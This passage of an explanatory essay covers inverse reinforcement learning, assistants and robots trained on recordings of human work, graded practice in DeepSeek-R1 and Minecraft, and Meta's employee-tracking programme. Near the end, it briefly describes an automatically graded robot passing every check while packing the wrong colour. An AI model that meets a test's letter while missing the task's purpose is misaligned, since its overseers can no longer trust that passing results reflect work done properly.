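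Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as chess, where it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows the egg example from earlier work. A goal can also carry over to situations where movements don't. If Kirubakaran's factory switched from plastic wrapping to boxes, her recorded movements would be little use to a robot, but the goal of getting a clean, folded apron into its package would still apply.

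Economists were estimating preferences from choices well before 1998. In 1987 John Rust inferred the costs that Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, weighed when deciding whether to replace an engine. Economists want such estimates because they can use them to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated what buyers wanted under the high tax, then calculated what buyers would do under different taxes. In the model, lowering the tax on cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

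The largest published use of IRL, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in Google Maps. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and hills, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

### A model of imperfect choice

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts perfectly. Most later methods allow for mistakes but assume that a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. The standard formula for the probability of each action follows from assuming that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their rewards.

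Call the odds f(x) when the difference is x. If A is better than B by x, and B is better than C by y, then A is better than C by x + y. But the odds of A over C also equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so

f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y)

The only steadily increasing functions with this property are exponentials, f(x) = exp(βx), where β is a positive number. The probability of an action is therefore proportional to exp(β × reward):

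P(A) = exp(β × reward of A) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all available actions)

Here β describes how carefully the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. When an action has later consequences, "reward" in this formula means the total reward the person can expect from then on.

Economists get the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses the best action, but uses facts the analyst can't see, such as a rattle that Zurcher heard but that wasn't in the mileage records. The analyst treats the effect of these hidden facts as random. So the randomness usually represents the demonstrator's mistakes in machine learning and the analyst's ignorance in economics, and the choices alone can't show which interpretation is right. Goldberg had the same difficulty with clinicians who departed from their own formulas, and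 he needed the patients' diagnoses to tell insight from inconsistency.

Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so exp(β × reward difference) = 4, and β × reward difference = ln 4, or about 1.39. The same choices fit a strong preference acted on carelessly or a weak one acted on carefully.

| Explanation | β | Reward difference | Chance of A | Chance of A if β became 1.39 |
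| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong preference, careless choice | 0.139 | 10 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Moderate preference, moderate care | 1.39 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Weak preference, careful choice | 13.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 53% |

With more observations, we could measure the 80% more exactly, but we still couldn't separate the two factors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that rescaling the reward has no observable effect if the noise is rescaled to match.

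This does little harm if a person has the same β for everything, because doubling all the rewards leaves the best action unchanged. It matters when carefulness varies between people or between parts of a job. A packer who folds an apron's strings inward 80% of the time may hardly mind how they are folded, or she may mind a lot but be in a hurry.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In Ng and Russell's version of the problem, a reward of zero for every action is always a solution, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They therefore preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The noisy-choice model also excludes the zero reward in most cases, since someone with that reward would choose at random.

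Other ambiguities remain in both versions. Suppose a developer infers from footage that a packer earns 10 points for each wrapped apron. The footage would look the same if she also earned 5 points for picking an apron up and lost 5 for letting it go. She lets go of every apron she picks up, so the extra points always cancel.

In general, take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation. In the example, Φ is 5 while she is holding an apron and 0 otherwise. Now add

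Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole task everything in between cancels, and the total changes only by Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same however she does the work. (If later rewards count for less, the first term shrinks by the same factor.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem for the noisy-choice model: behaviour determines the reward only up to an extra term of this kind, however rich the data.

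The same behaviour is best under both sets of points only while actions have the same effects. Suppose the robot has to pack aprons made of a slippery fabric that slides out of its gripper. It would gain 5 points at every pick-up and never lose 5 for letting go, so its best plan would be to pick up the same apron again and again.

So the ambiguity does least harm when a machine works in the same conditions as the recordings. Google Maps nearly does, since it recommends routes on much the same roads that travellers had used. But reward learning was supposed to do better than imitation in new conditions, where the ambiguity does most harm.

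*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on the differences in value between actions, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a given situation doesn't change the choices. An analyst can get a single answer by adding an assumption, for example that doing nothing always earns zero. But this is a convention, and if doing nothing actually earns less than zero, the inferred reward will be wrong.

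A better remedy, where possible, is to watch the person in different conditions. A packer given the slippery fabric would not keep dropping it to earn more pick-ups, so watching one such shift would rule out the extra points. Itzhak Perlman's badly tuned violin was informative for the same reason. In principle, watching perfect behaviour under enough different conditions removes this ambiguity completely.

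### Separating wants from mistakes

Varied conditions are not enough if the person's behaviour is imperfect in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including their biases and blunders. They assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help. Even then, each of these pairs fits perfectly:

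| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Does the same things whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| A sensible account of the person's planning, but applied to the opposite of the reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

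The last pair, the most alarming, describes someone who wants the opposite of what we think they want and is systematically bad at getting it. A machine that acted on this description would try to bring about whatever the person had been trying to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude these absurd ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour must together generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three pairs need only that program and a few extra lines, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible account it reverses, so it is about as simple as that account.

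They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to say which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. We readily call that a bias, and we call paying more for better chocolate a preference. But the behaviour doesn't come with these labels, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

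This part of the argument is weaker. The sensible account may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour might contain the person's real wants. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't lead physicists to the right laws, since they could always replace a law with a list of everything that happens.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post on the paper, points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use, but the choice does matter with preferences, because a machine trying to help would do opposite things under a reward and its reverse. The proof about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't determine what someone wants from simplicity alone.

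*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model omits people's beliefs, the reward it infers can include the effects of those beliefs. For example, if a model of the machine shop Donald Roy studied left out what the operators expected the time-study men to do, the operators would appear to dislike fast work for its own sake.

People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that, with enough data, a small set of them will let a machine infer the rest.

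### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Every IRL method has to assume something about how people turn wants into actions, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate give exact conditions that determine which errors a wide class of these behavioural models can tolerate. They also argue that an error-free model of human behaviour "will never be realistically possible".

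Some errors are harmless. If a person's β is really 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every inferred reward difference is twice the true one, but the best action stays the same.

Errors about how far ahead people look can be much worse. Suppose oiling a machine takes five minutes and prevents a thirty-minute breakdown the next day. A worker who thinks only about the current shift never oils it. An analyst who assumes the worker plans for the whole week must conclude that thirty minutes of breakdown bothers him less than five minutes of oiling. A robot whose reward reflected that preference would let the machines break down, and no amount of footage of the same worker would correct the error.

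The method's output also doesn't show when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that in that case the calculation still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

More realistic models do predict people better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a model in which how far ahead a person plans can vary from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway, and tested the model on episodes it had not trained on. It correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' next actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

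The inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from a better description of how people plan. That is useful, but accurate prediction can't establish that the reward is right, because every pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's table predicts perfectly.

### Adding what the recordings lack

Recording more people can help, provided someone can say how good each of them is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They then discard every reward function under which any demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit.

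Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator is good enough and does something new. If the earlier recordings cover ten combinations of situation and action, and the new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on other combinations, the guarantee requires their limit to be below 0.20 / 10 = 0.02 on the paper's scale. No demonstrator has to be excellent at the whole job.

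Behavioural clones did best with one person's records. This method can combine several people's records because it uses each person's to rule out some possible goals, instead of blending their movements. But it assumes that all the demonstrators share one goal. The declared limits are assumptions too, about people's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind can't be inferred from behaviour.

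Another source of assumptions is a model that has already learned a good deal about what people usually want. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer a goal from between one and three demonstrations:

1. A model trained on images and text looks at the demonstrations and proposes several goals, each written as a short computer program.
2. A planning program works out how else someone could have reached each goal.
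3. The system scores each goal by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the aim.
4. The model revises its proposals in the light of the scores, and the cycle repeats.
5. In a new scene, the robot makes a fresh plan for the best-scoring goal.

The alternatives in the second step are essential. A detour suggests an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. Similarly, if someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, that is good evidence that they wanted it upright, because few of the easy ways of moving a mug would keep it upright by accident.

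The robot succeeded more often than robots that used a similar model without this scoring, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The scenes had new layouts and objects, which is the stricter test that inferred goals should be put to. The result supports Russell's original hope that goals can carry over to new situations where movements don't. But the researchers knew what each demonstration was for, so they could check the answer, and the robot only picked things up, moved them and put them down.

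Sometimes the best source of information about a demonstrator's goal is the demonstrator. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the coffee.

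In the noisy-choice model, Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β. A feature's weight is how much the person cares about it, and the recordings determine only β × weight. If β for the laptop is close to zero because the person wasn't paying attention to it, any weight fits the data equally well.

Their system looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, much as Bernstein's later work suggests looking for what stays constant. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about, for example, the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account.

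Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved its choices by 0.021, about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements available. Its choices got worse by 0.018 when it simply asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed people what it had learned so far.

The effect is small, and the robot always named the right feature, which made the task easier. The experiment also combined the explanation with a special weighting of the new demonstrations, so the explanation may not account for the whole effect. But the participants already knew they were supposed to keep the cup away from the laptop and were willing to share this, and their unprompted demonstrations still didn't show it. McDermott had found the same with Digital's experts, who supplied missing rules when they saw a specific mistake.

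People can also push the robot's arm further from the laptop. This fits the noisy-choice model directly, because the person is choosing one path over another. A stated reason can be even more useful. Someone who says "coffee would ruin the laptop" has also told the robot that an empty cup can pass close by. Clancey found that MYCIN's rules could not support this sort of exception without the reasons behind them.

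### Doing a task and showing it

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may act differently, and that often helps. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that when a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, the behaviour that would be best for the person alone is not generally best for the pair. The person may do better to teach as well as do the task.

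Suppose there are two goals, one straight to the right and the other up and to the right. Someone heading for the upper goal can go up first or right first, and does each half the time. Someone heading for the other goes right first 90% of the time. A watcher who thinks the goals equally likely, and sees a first step up, should give the upper goal a probability of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

After a first step to the right, the figure is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%. Going up first takes no extra effort, and the watcher learns much more from it.

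*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people take advantage of this. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where some routes were more revealing than others, participants who were showing a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

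In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to step on safe tiles and often moved back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. Both groups won about the same number of points.

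The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing someone else how to do it. An efficient route that misses the purple tiles could mean that purple is dangerous or just that the tiles were out of the way. A person who walks over purple without needing to shows that it isn't dangerous.

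A policy that imitated people who were demonstrating a task would also copy their pointless back-and-forth. But for inferring the goal, a recording of someone teaching, such as one of Frank Gilbreth's bricklayers, may be better than a recording of the same person working.

In most footage of ordinary work, people are doing a task rather than demonstrating it. A worker who doesn't know that a machine will learn from her has no reason to make her goals clear, and her work may reflect penalties her employer set. One who knows and objects could anticipate what the machine will infer and make her goals harder to work out. Even a willing worker takes the shortest way when she has an order to finish. If Kirubakaran had known what her camera was for and had wanted the robot to learn, she might have held a torn apron up to the lens before putting it aside. On a normal shift she would just put it aside,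 and the footage might not show why.

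## 2020–2026: What systems have learned from recordings of ordinary work

Customer-service agents leave a fuller record of their work than a packer wearing a head camera does. The chat software keeps every word, and the company usually knows how long each chat took and whether it solved the customer's problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied what happened when a large software company gave its support agents an assistant trained on such records. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States.

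### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

The assistant was a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, that an AI firm had trained further on past chats. Each chat had labels for its outcome, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and the firm also marked the chats of "top" agents. The firm didn't need a list of what those agents did differently. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, contrast this kind of learning with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules came from interviews.

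During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant. They got it at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the training sessions and the company had bought a limited number of licences. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, which might have biased the comparison, but 22 agents who got the assistant in a small randomised pilot improved by a similar amount.

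On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 1.97 to 2.27. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer ratings. The assistant had learned from the best agents, so it could add little to what they already knew. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Kaufmann and Wittmann had found a similar pattern, in which formulas fitted to people's judgements beat novices by much more than they beat experts.

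The agents seem to have learned something from the assistant rather than only pasting in its suggestions. During occasional software breakdowns lasting minutes or hours, their chats stayed shorter than before they got the assistant, and the improvement grew the longer they had been using it. The improvement appeared in agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not in those who had mostly ignored them. These estimates are noisy, and the chats during a breakdown may have been unusual.

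Systems trained on recordings of ordinary work may have learned tacit practices, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, as the best agents often do. When agents used the assistant, the wording of low-skilled and high-skilled agents became more alike, with a similarity score rising from 0.55 to 0.61 (1 means identical in meaning). We would expect this if habits passed from the best agents to the novices without anyone stating them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the topics of the chats may have changed too.

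Other features of the assistant could also explain the gain. It improved agents' English and pointed them to documents they might not have found, and the AI firm had deliberately trained it to favour empathetic replies. Nobody tested a version trained without the top agents' chats, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the top agents' skill.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Customers gave higher ratings but came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The top fifth of agents did worse on both measures, perhaps because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

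Judged by ratings alone, Alibaba's assistant would have seemed better at solving problems than it was. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues had only ratings of this kind.

A successful assistant may also make the next round of recordings less useful. At the American company, even the top agents followed more of its suggestions over time, although the quality of their chats declined. Later chats therefore contain more of the assistant's wording and possibly fewer new solutions from the people it was supposed to learn from.

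### From a head camera to a robot's hand

A chat log contains the very words that the assistant has to produce, but a video of someone's hands contains no commands for a robot. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe how the chip company NVIDIA turned 20,854 hours of first-person video into training data:

1. Software works out how the camera moved, so that it can separate the hand's movement from the head's.
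2. It estimates the position of 21 points on each hand.
3. It expresses each wrist's movement relative to where the wrist started, and converts the finger positions into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand.
4. A model learns to predict the next short series of these movements from the camera image and a written instruction.
5. The model then trains on 344 tasks that both people and robots performed in front of matching cameras. This takes about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.
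6. Finally, it learns a particular job from up to 100 demonstrations in which a person steers the robot.

The last step is close to how workers programmed the Unimate by leading its arm, except that the robot learns a policy instead of repeating one recorded motion.

NVIDIA's researchers tested the robot on five fiddly jobs, including unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. They skipped the fifth step to isolate the effect of the video. With 1,000 hours of human video, the robot's average score was 0.30 out of 1, and with 20,000 hours it was 0.71. The score gives partial credit, so a robot that picks up tongs but fails to lift the fruit still gets 0.4. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists three open questions about the result: how far the trend will continue, how much of the gain depends on a robot hand that closely resembles a human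 one, and whether the method works equally well for hands very unlike ours.

A harder test is whether a robot can learn something that appears only in the human video. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Their robot had learned from robot demonstrations to put eggs into cartons, but not to sort them. They filmed five hours of people sorting eggs by colour, then trained the robot on an even mix of this video and the old egg-packing data. Its sorting accuracy rose from 57%, roughly the result of placing eggs at random, to 78%.

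The robot had learned an immediate goal from video of people's hands, which the Gilbreths' wire models could not have taught it. However, the people in the video were repeating a task the researchers had given them, and annotators had described each step in words. The method also depended on earlier robot training, since models with little or no varied robot experience gained nothing from the human video.

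In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured how well each predicted a robot's movements. The two were close on familiar tasks, but on tasks new to both, the model that had started with human video had about 20% less error. An hour of human video contains many more actions, because people move faster than robots and pause less. The 100-hour samples contained about 45,000 human action sequences and only 8,000 robot ones.

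The most sobering results come from *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which kept the robot data fixed and changed only the amount of human video. Increasing the video from about 18 hours to about 1,850 raised the success rates of two types of model by between five and six percentage points in a simulated kitchen. With 240 trials for each result, either gain alone could be due to chance, though the two gains are similar.

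| Experiment | Human video | Test | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kareer and colleagues | 3 hours | Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Kareer and colleagues | 3 hours | Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Kareer and colleagues | 3 hours | Clear new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Kareer and colleagues | 5 hours | Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |
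| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | Three jobs with familiar objects | 40% | 92.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | The same jobs with new objects | 0% | 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,850 hours | Simulated kitchen tasks | 38.3% and 39.6% (with 18 hours) | 43.8% and 45.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the robots, tasks and scoring differ. The large gains for Ma and colleagues are over a model with no such training, rather than over one trained on robot recordings.

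Experimental results also conflict on whether robots still need robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that, with half an hour of recording time, training on robot demonstrations alone gave 65% success and training on human video alone gave 95%. Every mixture of the two did worse than human video alone. But *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment called DexWild in which too large a share of human video made the robot perform worse.

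The 90% success with new objects counts against a strong version of the historical prediction, that a recording helps only in the situations it covers. It doesn't refute the prediction, because 5,000 hours of varied video may well include similar objects. Variety seems to be the important factor. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of video sources with a similar amount from a single source, the error in predicting how far the wrist would travel was 2.8 to 5.7 times as large.

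### What the camera misses

With more video, Yuan and colleagues' predictions of where the wrist would travel improved by 10% to 20%, but their predictions of how the wrist would turn and what the fingers would do showed no consistent improvement. Kareer and colleagues didn't try to estimate how far a person's hand was open while it held something, and their robot learned gripping from robot data instead. Fingers are hard to follow on video because they are small and often hidden behind the object, and a tight grip can look just like a loose one.

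Sarusi (2026) measured this drawback in *GIFT*. He used a glove that sensed the bend of each finger and the force at each fingertip to record himself or another demonstrator holding a plastic cup, then trained three versions of a policy.

| What the policy could sense | Successful grasps | Typical grip force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera image only | 0 of 15 | – |
| Camera image and hand position | 25 of 25 | 2.55 newtons |
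| Camera image, hand position and force | 25 of 25 | 1.20 newtons |

The second version never dropped the cup, but it squeezed more than twice as hard as the third because it had no signal for when its grip was firm enough. A success rate alone would not have shown the difference. The test used one cup in one position, but the Objectways employee's smashed plate is an example of the same problem.

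Researchers are trying to recover the missing touch information. *TouchSight* (2026) acknowledges that vision cannot directly show when contact starts or how hard someone is gripping, but argues that video still contains clues. A model in *EgoTac* (2026), trained on 5.7 million images paired with touch measurements, estimated force from video with an average error below 0.06 newtons on recordings like those in its training data. In simulations for *Ego2Contact* (2026), robots that used predicted touch did better than robots with no sense of touch, but worse than robots with real touch sensors. So the loss of force information is partly a practical problem, which glove recordings and better models can reduce.

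Most recordings of competent work still contain few mistakes to recover from, as was true of Pomerleau's recordings of a driver. *EgoRecovery* (2026) observes that most projects use human video of tasks going normally, and proposes recording people recovering from failures.

Adding sensors will not capture the reason for a choice. Developers currently supply much of this information in words. Yuan and colleagues got better results when they cut the video into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal, and had a model write a detailed caption for each one. Captions with only a verb and an object worked less well. But even a detailed caption is a guess based only on the video. If a packer puts an apron aside because the customer has cancelled part of the order, the caption might read "places the apron on the left of the table", which is accurate but doesn't help with the next order.

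### Learning from screens

Recordings of office work avoid many of these difficulties. A screen recording can store exactly where someone clicked and what they typed, so nobody has to estimate finger positions. A developer can divide the recording into steps and train a model to predict each action from the current screen, the earlier actions and a written description of the task.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) trained and tested models on recordings of more than 2,000 tasks that people had carried out on 137 websites. On new tasks on familiar websites, the best model predicted 52% of the steps correctly but got every step right in only about 5% of the tasks. Most of its mistakes were choosing the wrong button or field. Agents have improved greatly since then, but an agent that gets most steps right can still fail many tasks, because small errors add up.

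The scoring also marked a step wrong if the model chose the search box where the person had used a menu, even if the search would have led to the same page. Like the comparison of a learner's wire model with an expert's, this measures resemblance to a recording, not whether the job got done.

A model can also infer a user's goal from a sequence of clicks. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, gave two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, records of people using websites and phone apps and asked what each person had been trying to do. People did best at this task, followed by Gemini and then GPT-4.

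A model could misread the intent behind a recorded action. Suppose a log shows someone searching for flights from Paris to Rome, sorting them by price and booking the second cheapest. They may have wanted the cheapest flight that arrived before noon, or the cheapest on an airline they trusted, or they may have clicked on the wrong line. "Book a cheap flight to Rome" is too vague to repeat the choice next week, and "book the second-cheapest flight" is precise but almost certainly not what they wanted. More bookings by the same person would help narrow down the intent, as varied conditions do in inverse reinforcement learning.

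In experiments like these, each person carried out one task with a written description, which gave a right answer to compare with. Ordinary work usually comes with no such description. An employee may have three tasks open at once, and some of the work leaves no trace on the screen. For example, a clerk who phones the supplier before approving an invoice makes the same click as one who approves it without reading it.

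### The case against pessimism

The history in the earlier sections could easily make these results look worse than they are. Ryle's chess pupil played badly because he had only maxims to go on, and the builders of expert systems struggled because they had to get rules out of experts. Large models need neither maxims nor experts' rules, because they learn from examples and pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, such as how to turn down a request politely. A model trained on millions of examples is also much closer than XCON to the Dreyfus brothers' picture of an expert, so their objection hardly applies to it.

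The results also far exceed those of earlier methods. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks require a long series of decisions, many in situations that no recording matches exactly, and the agents must notice and fix their own mistakes along the way. In software, then, machines trained on traces of human work can succeed even when the work is long or unfamiliar.

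This success is evidence for learning from recordings only to the extent that recordings produced it. Developers also let their models practise and graded the results, much as Taylor measured the results of his cutting trials instead of copying machinists.

### Recordings compared with graded practice

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear account of how the two combine. The researchers started with a model that had learned to predict trillions of words of text, including a great deal of computer code. Most of this text showed what people had written but not how they had worked it out. The researchers then had one version of the model practise on problems whose answers a computer could check. At this stage, they did not show the model how to solve the problems. The computer compared its final answers in mathematics with the correct ones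 and ran its code against tests.

On a mathematics contest for American high school students, this version's score rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Practice graded by outcomes therefore produced most of the improvement on that test. It also led the model to write reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, so the researchers trained the final version partly on readable examples.

But practice needs a reasonable starting point. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested this in the computer game Minecraft. Online videos of the game show the screen but not the keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their key presses and mouse actions, and trained a model to work out those inputs from the video. That model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second model learned to play by imitating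 the labelled video.

The researchers next rewarded the copying model for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. After this practice, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A model that was offered the same rewards but started from random behaviour learned almost nothing, because it hardly ever earned any.

Recordings gave the models a broad repertoire of things worth trying, and practice taught them which of these worked. In Minecraft, practice achieved almost nothing without the recordings, and a model trained only on the recordings could not make the pickaxe. Because success depended on both, these experiments can't show what percentage of it was due to recordings.

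DeepSeek also directly compared copying with practice. A smaller model scored 47% on the mathematics contest after practising and 72.6% after learning from the larger model's solutions instead. Copying can therefore beat practice when the demonstrator is much better than the learner. The solutions also included the larger model's step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had discarded wrong answers. Footage of a packer has neither advantage, because she doesn't explain her choices and nobody has marked which of them turned out well.

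The robots in the table above improved mainly because of recordings, since they learned by imitation throughout. Outcome-graded practice is now spreading to robots too, as in the RECAP method for jobs such as folding laundry. *Ego2Real* (2026) combines recordings and practice in another way. It records people's touch with gloves, then rewards a practising robot for touching an object in the same places, at the same times and with similar force. This gives the robot much more guidance than a pass or fail, but the reward still measures resemblance to a person, so a robot whose fingers are more slippery than human skin may be rewarded for using the wrong amount of force.

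Software suits graded practice because a computer can run thousands of tests without anyone watching. But the tests check only what somebody thought to test. A program that calculates every invoice correctly may be useless to a customer who needed the invoices in Spanish. A camera could grade packing automatically too, by checking that each apron is flat and its wrapper sealed. A robot that practised until it passed every time could still pack the wrong colour, unless someone at the factory had included the order in the check.

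## 2025–2026: How recorded workers responded, and who owns the recordings

Systems that learn from ordinary work need people to keep supplying recordings of it. In April 2026, Meta decided to collect such recordings from its employees in the United States. Many of them build AI systems, so they were better placed than most workers to understand what the recordings were for.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

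On 21 April a research scientist at Meta announced a programme called the Model Capability Initiative in an internal memo. New software would log employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The scientist said that Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

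The day before, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a larger aim, in which AI agents would do most of the work, employees would direct and review them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". This is much like DAgger, with employees as the experts who make the corrections. A spokesman confirmed that the new recordings would be among the inputs. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta confirmed in the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

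An employee asked Bosworth whether there was any way to opt out. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," he replied. The software could also record Gmail, and he suggested that anyone worried about this avoid checking personal email on a work computer.

The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Meta's tracking software covered more than 200 applications and websites and may have collected the contents of emails and chats, browsing history and changes to code. Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

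Some employees repeatedly ignored the software's consent request, and others found a way to disable the software in their device settings, according to heise's *After protests*. Employees also handed out flyers and promoted a petition. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees worried about the software capturing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. Employees also complained that the software drained laptop batteries and used a lot of home internet data.

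In June, after more than 1,500 people had signed the petition, Meta let employees pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also apply for an exemption, for instance if they handled sensitive material. Meta told them the software would summarise their activity instead of recording their exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

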